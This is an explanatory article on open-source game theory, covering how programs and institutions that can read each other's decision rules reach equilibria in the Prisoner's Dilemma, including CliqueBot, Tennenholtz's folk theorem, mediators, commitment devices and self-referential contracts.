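# Institution designs in open-source game theory: when agents that can inspect each other cooperate and when they defect

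## Games between players who can read each other's rules

Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's decision procedure before anyone acts. A player may be a piece of software with readable source code, or a company, agency or government that acts on published rules. In an ordinary game, each player knows the options and the payoffs but cannot see how the other decides. When players can see this, they can make their own conduct depend on it, and the result may change completely. Players who would defect against each other under standard theory may cooperate, and some that look cooperative turn out to defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use the name "open-source game theory" in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. It alludes to open-source software, whose code anyone may read.

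### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the work in the field concerns the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces the game with two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who ran an experiment on the game in early 1950, usually get the credit for discovering it. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners.

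The game doesn't have to involve crime. In another story from the same encyclopedia, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other prefers, and each may keep it or give it away. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap than none. Each therefore does better by keeping the cap, whatever the other does, but both would rather swap than keep their own caps.

Cooperating (C) means staying silent or handing over the cap, and defecting (D) means confessing or keeping the cap. The table below lists the payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell.

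| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

We can model cooperation as a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. If both players give, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one gives, the giver gets −1 and the receiver gets 3.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The game is symmetric, so Column reasons the same way, and both players get 0 when they could have had 2 each.

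A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation falls from 0 to −1. In every other cell, some player can gain by switching to defection. Either player can go from 2 to 3 when both cooperate, and the exploited player can go from −1 to 0 when only one does. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection (0, 0) to mutual cooperation (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement, unlike moving to (3, −1), which leaves the second player worse off. But neither player can move the game from (0, 0) to (2, 2) alone.

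A player's *punishment level*, or minimax payoff, is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability *q*. Row's best response is to defect, which brings Row 3*q* on average, and Column minimizes this by setting *q* to zero. The punishment level is therefore 0 for each player. A player gets −1 only by cooperating with a defector, and no one can force a player to cooperate. Any arrangement that gave a player less than 0 would fail, since that player could defect instead. An arrangement that gives both players 2 might hold if each had reason to expect 0 after breaking it.

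Repeating a game can give players a reason to cooperate, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. A single-round game doesn't allow this, and the standard version also rules out binding agreements. Open-source game theory keeps the single round, but each player submits a rule for choosing an action, which the other player can read, instead of the action itself.

### Handing in a rule instead of a move

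*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who must each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to keep their own disk closed while the other's is open, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each programmer submits a program to decide for them, and a shared computer runs the two programs. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file. One program can therefore take the other's text as input and choose an action based on it.

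This creates two games, one on top of the other. The *base game* is the ordinary game in which the programs finally act, here the Prisoner's Dilemma. The *program game* is the game between the designers, in which each designer's move is the choice of a program. If player 1 submits program *p* and player 2 submits program *q*, then *p* receives the text of *q* and returns an action *p*(*q*), while *q* receives the text of *p* and returns *q*(*p*). The designers get whatever the base game pays for those two actions:

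U₁(*p*, *q*) = u₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)) and U₂(*p*, *q*) = u₂(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)).

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each designer chooses a program to submit. It is a pair of programs (*p*\*, *q*\*) such that neither designer gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. In symbols, U₁(*p*\*, *q*\*) ≥ U₁(*p*, *q*\*) for every program *p* that player 1 could have submitted, and likewise for player 2.

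Two programs that each work by running the other may never produce an action, so the definition must rule this out. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only sets of programs in which every program halts on every other and returns an action. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops.

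The simplest programs do not use their input:

```
CooperateBot(opponent's code):  return C
DefectBot(opponent's code):     return D
```

Designers earn 2 each if both submit CooperateBot and 0 each if both submit DefectBot. If one submits CooperateBot and the other DefectBot, CooperateBot's designer gets −1 and DefectBot's designer gets 3. These payoffs match the original table, so if designers could choose only between these two programs, the program game would be the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and reading each other's code would not help them.

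Transparency can add equilibria, but it does not remove mutual defection, even when players can submit cleverer programs. If player 2 submits DefectBot, it returns D whatever program player 1 submits, so player 1 gets −1 if their program cooperates and 0 if it defects. Player 1 can get 0 by submitting DefectBot too, and no other program does better. Two DefectBots are therefore a program equilibrium no matter what other programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which players choose definite actions survives in the program game.

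Suppose two deterministic programs cooperate with each other, so each designer gets 2. A designer can do better only by getting 3, which requires a program that defects against the other side's program while that program still cooperates. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when both programs are *unexploitable*, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. CooperateBot is exploitable, so two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium. DefectBot is unexploitable, but only because it never cooperates with anyone. A designer wants an unexploitable program that still cooperates with some opponents, and Tennenholtz proved that such programs exist.

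### Why a rule must answer a rule

The natural rule "I will do whatever you do" does not work in a single simultaneous round, though it sounds fair and safe. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) explains why. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, and nothing settles which will happen. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits both commitments.

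Their commercial example has the same flaw. Two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each rule respond to the other player's rule rather than to the action it produces. A shop's advertisement must then determine a single price for each advertisement the competitor might print. For example, if both shops post a price of $500 and promise to undercut the other's *posted* price by $50, both sell at $450. Any program that takes the other program's text as input meets this requirement, as long as it halts.

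### Institutions as programs

Conditional rules need not be software, as the shops' advertisements show. Kalai and colleagues also count legal contracts among them, because each party agrees to honour the contract provided the other does. They give the further example of a divorce whose payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type by reputation, which serves the same purpose as readable source code. A tough lawyer is aggressive with everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else. On the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers bring their clients 2 each, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets 0.

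Duclaux and colleagues extend the list to company bylaws and government constitutions. Critch and colleagues mention companies that read each other's bylaws, and "decentralized autonomous organizations", which run their rules as software. The comparison is nearly literal for smart contracts (agreements written as code that a computer network executes), since anyone can read the code and the network does what it specifies. The comparison is looser for a ministry or a firm. It requires that the institution have a procedure that determines what it will do given what it learns about the other side, and that outsiders can find out what the procedure is. A treaty that binds a state only once its neighbour has ratified the same text comes close to meeting these conditions.

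Written rules are seldom an institution's whole decision procedure, though. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose representatives inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel and attach the records to a joint statement. Their example suggests that when the players consist of people, the theory requires much more disclosure than an exchange of bylaws.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, most obviously secrecy. In the basic program game, each side sees the other's exact program, which Duclaux and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. Kalai and colleagues relax it in one respect, by letting a player decline to commit and choose an action in private. This privacy has a drawback in their divorce example, where a flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse who comes without a lawyer, even one who meant to cooperate, because the lawyer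 can't tell what that spouse intends.

Institutions also break their own rules, which a program in the model cannot do because its text fully determines its behaviour. Critch and colleagues therefore stipulate that each institution sees the other's "true operating procedures". If a firm instead publishes a cooperative policy while its staff quietly defect, and its partner relies on that policy, the firm receives a payoff of 3. Duclaux and colleagues show that if both players can always change what they do without changing what the other side observes, the program game has no pure equilibrium outcomes beyond those of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

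Rules that can be amended later cause a similar problem. In the model, designers submit their programs once and cannot take them back. Kalai and colleagues trace the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a player can gain by handing the decision to an agent with irreversible instructions. But boards amend bylaws and parliaments repeal statutes. If a player can rewrite its rule after the other side has read it and before anyone acts, the other side cannot rely on what it read. Long notice periods or supermajority requirements may bring an institution closer to the model, but few institutions bind themselves completely.

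Critch and colleagues offer a partial defence of the transparency assumption. They argue that the usual account of Nash equilibrium already assumes players hold correct beliefs about each other, and that whatever gives them those beliefs could often reveal their rules too. This argument is persuasive for games in which a player's best move depends on what the other does. It is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defection is better. Strangers can therefore reach mutual defection, but to cooperate through readable rules they need someone to arrange for those rules to be disclosed.

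### Which rules cooperate

The rules that players can adopt range from CooperateBot to DefectBot, and the interesting designs lie between them. A lenient rule cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect, while a stricter one defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of the strict rule cooperate with each other and two copies of the lenient rule defect, provided the programs can search through long enough proofs. Most people would expect the reverse. When the researchers put the strict case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95% guessed wrong. The poll was informal and people had just discussed the problem in small groups, so the percentage should not carry much weight, but the respondents were used to reasoning about programs.

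These games are hard to reason about partly because payoffs depend on the pair of rules, while people judge each rule alone, as they would judge a person, and see a lenient one as the better partner. CooperateBot is as lenient as a rule can be, and it gives the other designer every reason to submit DefectBot. The games are also hard because the analysis is circular. When each program bases its action on an analysis of the other, the analysis of either one has to include an analysis of itself. Ordinary reasoning about this loop tends to reach no answer or the wrong one.

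Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assume that designers are in equilibrium with one another when the designers cannot predict how a single match between their programs will end. On that view, one has to establish what two given rules do when they meet before asking whether anyone would want to submit them.

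## Programs that recognise their own copies, 1984 to 2004

A program can predict what an exact copy of itself will do without analysing the copy's code. A computer can easily check whether two program texts match, and if they do, both programs receive the same input and do the same thing. The earliest cooperative programs in the field use this comparison. The economist Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to go to print.

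### The argument from similarity

Howard started from an argument for cooperation that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had put forward in 1966. If both players are completely rational and face the same payoffs, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then possible, and both players do better under mutual cooperation. The standard reply is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each still gains 1 by defecting.

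Howard didn't try to settle this dispute, which soon runs into free will and backward causation. He replaced the players with programs, which gave "similar" an exact meaning: two players are of the same type if they have the same program. The idea of recognising types came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical encodings of their programs) written on their foreheads. Howard called the resulting strategy MIRROR. Its usual name today is CliqueBot:

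```
CliqueBot(opponent's code):
    if opponent's code = my own code:  return C
    otherwise:                         return D
```

If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs return C, and each designer gets 2. If designer 1 instead submits any other program, the texts differ and designer 2's CliqueBot returns D. Designer 1 then gets −1 if the new program cooperates, 0 if it defects, and something in between if it randomises, so even the best deviation lowers designer 1's payoff from 2 to 0. CliqueBot is therefore unexploitable, but unlike DefectBot it cooperates with exact copies of itself.

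The payoffs among the three programs introduced so far are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Against these opponents, CliqueBot never earns less than DefectBot, and it earns 2 more against its own copy. Like DefectBot, it defects against CooperateBot.

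Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. With five DefectBots and five CliqueBots, each CliqueBot earns 8 in total, 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and nothing from the DefectBots, while each DefectBot earns 0. Howard's own table assigns 1 to mutual defection, so his totals are 13 and 9. A lone CliqueBot among DefectBots would also earn 0, so CliqueBots gain only when there are at least two of them. Once everyone plays CliqueBot, a small group of invaders does badly because almost every program they meet defects against them.

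Howard gave two answers to the objection that two players with the same program are really a single player and so face no Prisoner's Dilemma. First, a program could compare only the subroutine that its opponent uses for this game, so the two programs could differ in everything else. Second, one could write two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. P and Q would cooperate with each other and defect against their own copies. The method therefore works even when the players are not alike, provided each program recognises a text that is certain to cooperate in return.

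Biologists have considered a similar mechanism, the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others who have the label. A mutant with the label but without the altruism could exploit those who have both. Howard pointed out that CliqueBot doesn't have this weakness, because its label is its whole program, including the line that makes it cooperate.

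### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but it cannot store a complete copy of itself because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard solved this with a standard method from mathematical logic, in which the program stores half of its text and uses that half twice.

His version in English consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The reader checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. A text that passes both checks is identical to the original. Howard's appendix does the same with a BASIC program of 37 lines. The first 18 lines make the comparison, the next 18 store those lines as data, and the last line marks the end. The program goes through its stored lines twice, comparing them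 first with the opponent's first 18 lines and then, after putting the word DATA in front of each, with the opponent's next 18.

CliqueBot can therefore work in the basic program game, where each program receives only the other program's text. Tennenholtz used a simpler method and included a term for "my program" in his programming language.

### Fast programs and slow ones

Howard also considered a program that can cooperate with opponents whose text differs from its own. Suppose some programs run on much faster computers than others, and all have the same time to answer. A fast program can then compute a slow opponent's move and copy it, a strategy Howard called TAT-FOR-TAT. A slow program gets 2 by cooperating with it and 0 by defecting, so the designer of a slow program does best to store a copy of the fast program's text and have the slow program cooperate when its opponent's text matches.

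If several designers do this, the fast programs do better than the slow ones. They get cooperation from slow programs of every type, while slow programs of different types still defect against each other. But Howard noted that for any program there is another that can run long enough to forecast its moves, so no program is better than all the others. His solution also requires one program to be faster than the other, because two equally fast programs that each try to forecast the other never finish. He set a time limit to prevent this.

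### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The economist Ariel Rubinstein discussed programs that read each other in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and extended the result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium", defined a formal language for it, and proved a theorem about games with any finite number of players and actions. His programs can also return probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability 0.4".

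A set of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* in Tennenholtz's sense if the players can produce it by some choice of strategies, with each player randomising independently. His theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their punishment level. Economists call such a result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one for repeated games that was well known among game theorists before anyone published it.

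With two players, no equilibrium can give a player less than the punishment level, because each player can submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. That payoff equals the punishment level by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the program is DefectBot, which guarantees 0.

The other half of the theorem says that every payoff meeting the two conditions is available, and Tennenholtz proved it by writing the program. First the designers fix a target strategy for each player that together produce the desired payoffs. Then they all submit the same text, which contains the target strategies and also the strategies that would hold each player to the punishment level. For two players it looks like this:

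```
TargetBot(opponent's code, my seat):
    if opponent's code ≠ my own code:  play the punishment strategy against the opponent
    otherwise:                         play the target strategy for my seat
```

The "seat" is the player's number, which lets identical texts act differently, for example when the target has player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate. If everyone submits the text, all the comparisons succeed and everyone plays the target. If one player submits anything else, every other program detects the difference and plays its part in the punishment. The deviator then gets at most the punishment level, which is no more than its payoff from the target.

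With three or more players, the program checks the other players' texts in order and punishes the first player whose text differs from its own. If two players deviate together, the program might therefore punish only one of them. This doesn't affect the theorem, because a Nash equilibrium has to withstand only one player's deviation at a time.

The proof follows the same plan as the folk theorems for repeated games, except that punishment is immediate, because the deviation is visible in the deviator's program text before anyone acts.

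Independent randomisation limits the theorem in some games. Suppose two colleagues want to meet at one of their two offices. The host gets 2 and the visitor 1, and both get 0 if they go to different offices. They could average 1.5 each by both following a single coin toss. Two programs that randomise separately can't match this, because they sometimes send the colleagues to different offices. Tennenholtz left mixtures of programs to later work, and the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers such cases. The limit doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because each player's cooperation lowers that player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does.

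### Unequal and bad equilibria

The folk theorem is usually presented as good news for cooperation, but it applies just as well to arrangements that one player would hate. Suppose both designers submit this program:

```
UnequalBot(opponent's code, my seat):
    if opponent's code ≠ my own code:  return D
    if my seat = 1:                    return D with probability 0.6, otherwise C
    if my seat = 2:                    return C
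```

Player 2 always cooperates, and player 1 defects 60% of the time. Their average payoffs are:

Player 1: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6

Player 2: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2

These two programs form a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing programs alone. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's program defects and player 2 gets at most 0, which is less than 0.2. Player 2 would prefer that both players submit CliqueBot, which would bring player 2 a payoff of 2. But if only player 2 switches to CliqueBot, the texts no longer match, both programs defect, and player 2 gets 0. Player 1 can't defect more often without submitting a different text, which also brings at most 0.

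Player 1 can do slightly better than this. If player 1 defects with probability *p* and player 2 always cooperates, their payoffs are 2 + *p* and 2 − 3*p*. Player 2's payoff is at least 0 when *p* is at most 2/3, so player 1 can get at most about 2.67. At that limit, player 2 gets 0 and stays in the arrangement only because no deviation does better.

The equilibrium payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (2.67, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.67). The corner at (0, 0) is mutual defection, which two DefectBots still produce. The theorem therefore shows that readable programs *can* support mutual cooperation, but not that designers should expect it. It doesn't explain how designers would choose among these equilibria, and two designers who write programs for different equilibria may reach neither.

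### One extra space

CliqueBot compares every character of its source code with its opponent's, including those that don't affect what the program does. If one designer calls a variable `opponent` and the other calls it `other`, the texts differ, both programs defect, and each designer gets 0 instead of 2. A version written in Python never matches one written in Java, even if the two follow the same steps.

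Howard pointed out in 1988 that anyone could insert a few spaces in one line of his BASIC program, change the stored copy to match, and obtain a new type that cooperates only with its own copies. Ten identical CliqueBots in his tournament would earn 18 each, but only 8 each if five of them had an extra space. Howard remarked that people also divide over minute differences.

The problem gets worse as the number of players grows. Suppose ten designers mean to submit the same text, and each has an independent 5% chance of making a harmless slip. All ten texts match only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The rest of the time, the programs punish someone who did not intend to cheat. Tennenholtz deals separately with programs too badly written to run, by assuming that whoever submits one gets a very low payoff. But if a working program has a misplaced space, the other programs punish it as an ordinary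 deviation.

Later researchers have been fairly dismissive of the copy check for this reason. Critch and colleagues call it a "fairly trivial" way to reach cooperation and cite Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues' objection that it is too fragile for practical use. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), call the equilibria behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle". Their criticism applies to more than CliqueBot, since every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's proof relies on the same comparison of texts.

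### Agreeing on a standard text

Designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a standard text beforehand. Nobody would have to enforce the agreement, because a designer who expects the others to submit the standard text would do worse by submitting anything else. A trade association, for example, could publish the text for its members to copy exactly.

The designers of CliqueBots must be able to communicate, or at least use a version from the same publisher. If there are *n* equally natural ways to write CliqueBot and two designers each pick one at random, they match with probability 1/*n* and each earn 2/*n* on average. With a hundred versions, each earns an average of 0.02.

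They also need a common programming language. Critch and colleagues count it as a shortcoming that Tennenholtz invented one for his programs.

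## Mediators and binding commitments, 2004 to 2013

Two designers who share no programming language, or cannot agree on a program text, can both delegate the decision to the same third party. A *mediator* is a third party that acts for the players who delegate to it, much as a broker acts for investors. It always follows its published rules, but players remain free to choose their own actions instead of using it. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied which outcomes a mediator can make stable, even against groups of players who deviate together.

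### A mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will defect for that player. Each player now has three options:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
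| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Delegate** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by either defecting or delegating, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. If Column defects, Row gets 0 either way. If Column delegates, Row gets 0 by defecting and 2 by delegating. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, so it *weakly dominates* defecting. Delegating also beats cooperating, whatever Column does.

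Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium, with 2 for each player. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that the other will defect gets 0 from either defecting or delegating. But if Row thinks that Column will delegate with probability *q*, Row expects to gain 2*q* by delegating instead of defecting, so Row should delegate whenever *q* is above zero. A small fee would make mutual defection more stable. If the mediator charged each player 0.1 to delegate, a player would delegate only when the chance that the other did so was above 5%.

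Whether mutual delegation is an equilibrium depends on how the mediator plays for a lone delegator. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a lone delegator would get −1 against a defector. Either player could also raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting instead of delegating, so mutual delegation would no longer be an equilibrium.

Every payoff in the table matches the corresponding one for CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots fail to cooperate if one has an extra space in its code, whereas two players who delegate only need to pick the same mediator. But both players must trust the mediator to do what it announced. Programs also require some trust, because their designers rely on a shared computer to run them as written.

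### Groups that leave together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their choice alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of players can change their choices together in a way that makes every member better off. Mutual defection doesn't meet this condition, because both players gain if they switch to delegating together. Mutual delegation does meet it. The two players' payoffs never add up to more than 4, so no joint change can give both of them more than 2.

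With more players, a mediator can deter a group from breaking away through the actions it takes for those who stay. It cannot deter a group that includes everyone, because no players are left for it to act for. It must therefore choose an outcome that the players as a whole cannot improve on, and even this may not be enough if a smaller group can do well alone.

Tennenholtz reports two results for symmetric games, in which the players are interchangeable. The first concerns groups of any size. If the game's *core* (the set of ways to divide the total gains so that no group could get more for its members by acting alone) is not empty, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in a strong equilibrium. The second concerns groups of at most *k* players. If *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*) divides the number of players, a mediator can achieve the highest total and withstand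 every such group. Otherwise, some games have a stable arrangement of this kind and others have none. Tennenholtz points out that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could withstand groups of up to five in any symmetric game among them, though he adds that members are not allowed to hand their votes to a mediator.

A small game helps explain why divisibility matters. Suppose players can earn money only in pairs, and each pair earns 6, which its members can split in any whole amounts. With four players, the mediator can form two pairs and give everyone 3. No two players could then both get more by leaving together. With three players, only one pair can form, so the three get at most 6 in total. The mediator might give 3 to two players and nothing to the third, but the third could then offer one of the others 4 and keep 2. It might choose the pair at random, which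 gives everyone 2 on average, but any two players could leave and take 3 each. Whatever the mediator does with three players, some two of them could both do better by leaving as a pair.

A mediator's information also affects what it can achieve. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class that can bring about fair and efficient outcomes from which no group of players has reason to deviate.

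### Binding oneself

The players don't need a common mediator if each can bind itself. Kalai and colleagues give each player a set of *commitment devices*, which are binding, visible rules that fix a player's action as a function of the other player's rule. If player 1 picks device *d*₁ and player 2 picks *d*₂, the *response function* R gives the pair of actions that follows, R(*d*₁, *d*₂). One can write R as a table with a row for each of player 1's devices, a column for each of player 2's, and a pair of actions in every cell, and any such table is allowed. The flexible and tough lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example are two rows of the table, and hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates the alternatives for the same reason that delegating does.

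Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be *voluntary*. For every action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player does. The other player's devices must respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices, so that a player who declines to commit can keep the choice of action private. A player who can decline to commit can always secure the punishment level. Without this requirement, player 1's only device might be one that always cooperates. Player 2 would then defect, and player 1 would get −1, which is less than the punishment level.

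Commitment devices can also give an average of 1.5 each to the two colleagues who want to meet at one of their offices, where the host gets 2 and the visitor gets 1. Tennenholtz's programs could not do this. Kalai et al. solve a problem of this form with a contract in which each player submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, they meet at player 1's office, and if they differ, at player 2's. A player who picks a number at random gets 1.5 on average whatever the other writes. The contract therefore works like a fair coin toss, but doesn't require a trusted outsider.

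The envelopes prevent either player from seeing the other's number first and using it to choose the office. Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to do this without physical envelopes. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract depends on whether the two players chose the same number of factors. In practice, nobody else can factor the number, and the player who made it can easily reveal the factors afterwards.

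### The commitment folk theorem

The general proof turns the envelopes into a device that works for any game with two players and finitely many actions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2. If a fair coin decided which of them relinquished, each would get 5 on average. They do worse than this if they randomise separately, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each relinquishes with probability *p*, each gets 2(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which reaches a maximum of only 3.125 when *p* is 3/8.

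In the proof, each player submits a device with three parts: a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are the same, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome from the plan. Here the plan could be that Row fights and Column relinquishes if the result is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3, and Row fights. As long as one player draws its number evenly from the whole range, every result is equally likely whatever number the other submits, so the other player can't change the odds.

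If the plans differ, or either player declines to commit, both take their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player's fallback is the action that holds the other to the punishment level, which is fighting in this game. A player who names a different plan therefore gets at most 2 instead of 5.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that any such game has a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria cover every payoff the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets at least the punishment level. This includes the payoffs that Tennenholtz's folk theorem missed because its players randomised separately.

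The proof depends on a carefully chosen set of devices. In some games a player can punish the other only by being unpredictable, so the player must draw the fallback at random before submitting the device. The punishment would fail if the other player's device could read the fallback and react to it, so Kalai and colleagues leave such devices out of the set. Designers who can submit any program would need some other protection, such as a program that punishes every opponent that reacts to its fallback.

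The set of devices also has to be infinite in most games. A finite set can approximate the required payoffs as closely as desired, but it can cover them exactly only if they form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they form a four-sided region with slanting sides, so even this simple game needs infinitely many devices to cover them exactly.

Players still have to settle on the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. This answer is reasonable when both sides want roughly the same contract, but less convincing when they prefer different ones.

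### Price-matching guarantees

Shops use a commitment device when they promise to match a competitor's price. The promise can weaken competition between them, even though customers may take it as a sign that prices are low.

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing to supply. A hundred customers will each pay up to $500 for one. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge $500, each takes in $25,000. If one shop cuts its price to $490, it wins all the customers and takes in $49,000. The other shop then has reason to charge even less, and the price falls towards zero, the cost of supply.

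If both shops promise to match any price the other posts, a shop that cuts its price to $490 wins no extra customers, because the other shop's price drops to $490 at the same moment. Each shop sells to fifty people and takes in $24,500, which is $500 less than if both had posted $500. Each shop's guarantee therefore removes the other's incentive to cut its price. Posting $500 is never worse than posting less, since the guarantee lowers the shop's price anyway if its competitor posts something lower. Kalai and colleagues cite 1986 work by Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite, and by Steven Salop, showing that such clauses can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

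In game-theoretic terms this is a success, since two players in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma have escaped mutual defection. But the customers, who are not players, pay $500 for something that competition would have made almost free. The folk theorems cover only the payoffs of those who submit rules, not the harm that a device for helping them cooperate may do to everyone else.

### Promises that fix no outcome

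The shops' guarantee works because it refers to a posted price. Promises that refer to the other player's action may be consistent with more than one outcome, or with none. For example, if one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises.

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, aimed to let contracts refer to one another without this problem. Their 2009 working paper adds the case of two economists who each demand a contract guaranteeing a higher salary than anyone else in the department. An outside arbiter could settle such conflicts by picking an outcome, but then the players would no longer be governing themselves by contract.

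An older remedy, proposed by the game theorist Nigel Howard in 1971 (not the Howard who wrote the self-recognising BASIC program), arranges commitments in levels. At the lowest level a player picks an action, at the next a response to the other player's action, at the next a response to that response, and so on without end. Every commitment refers only to a lower level, so commitments cannot refer to each other in a circle. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model found few applications because it is complex.

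A hierarchy of levels also excludes reciprocal contracts, which people often want to write. Peters and Szentes give the example of state income tax. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state, as long as their home state has a reciprocal agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania could tax that state's residents and lose nothing, so it would be unwise to exempt them. The other state's law therefore has to be conditional too. A reciprocal law is then one that exempts the residents of states with a reciprocal law, so its definition refers to itself.

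One could add an item called "the reciprocal contract" to the list of permitted contracts and stipulate that if both states choose it, each exempts the other. Peters and Szentes object that this assumes the desired result. The approach also needs a new term for every new kind of agreement, such as a full exemption by one state in return for a partial exemption by the other.

### A contract that refers to itself

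Their alternative fixes one formal language that can express ordinary arithmetic and allows any contract the parties can write in it. Every finite text in such a language has a Gödel number, so a contract can be a function that takes the number of the other side's contract and returns an action. The only remaining question is how a contract can refer to its own number.

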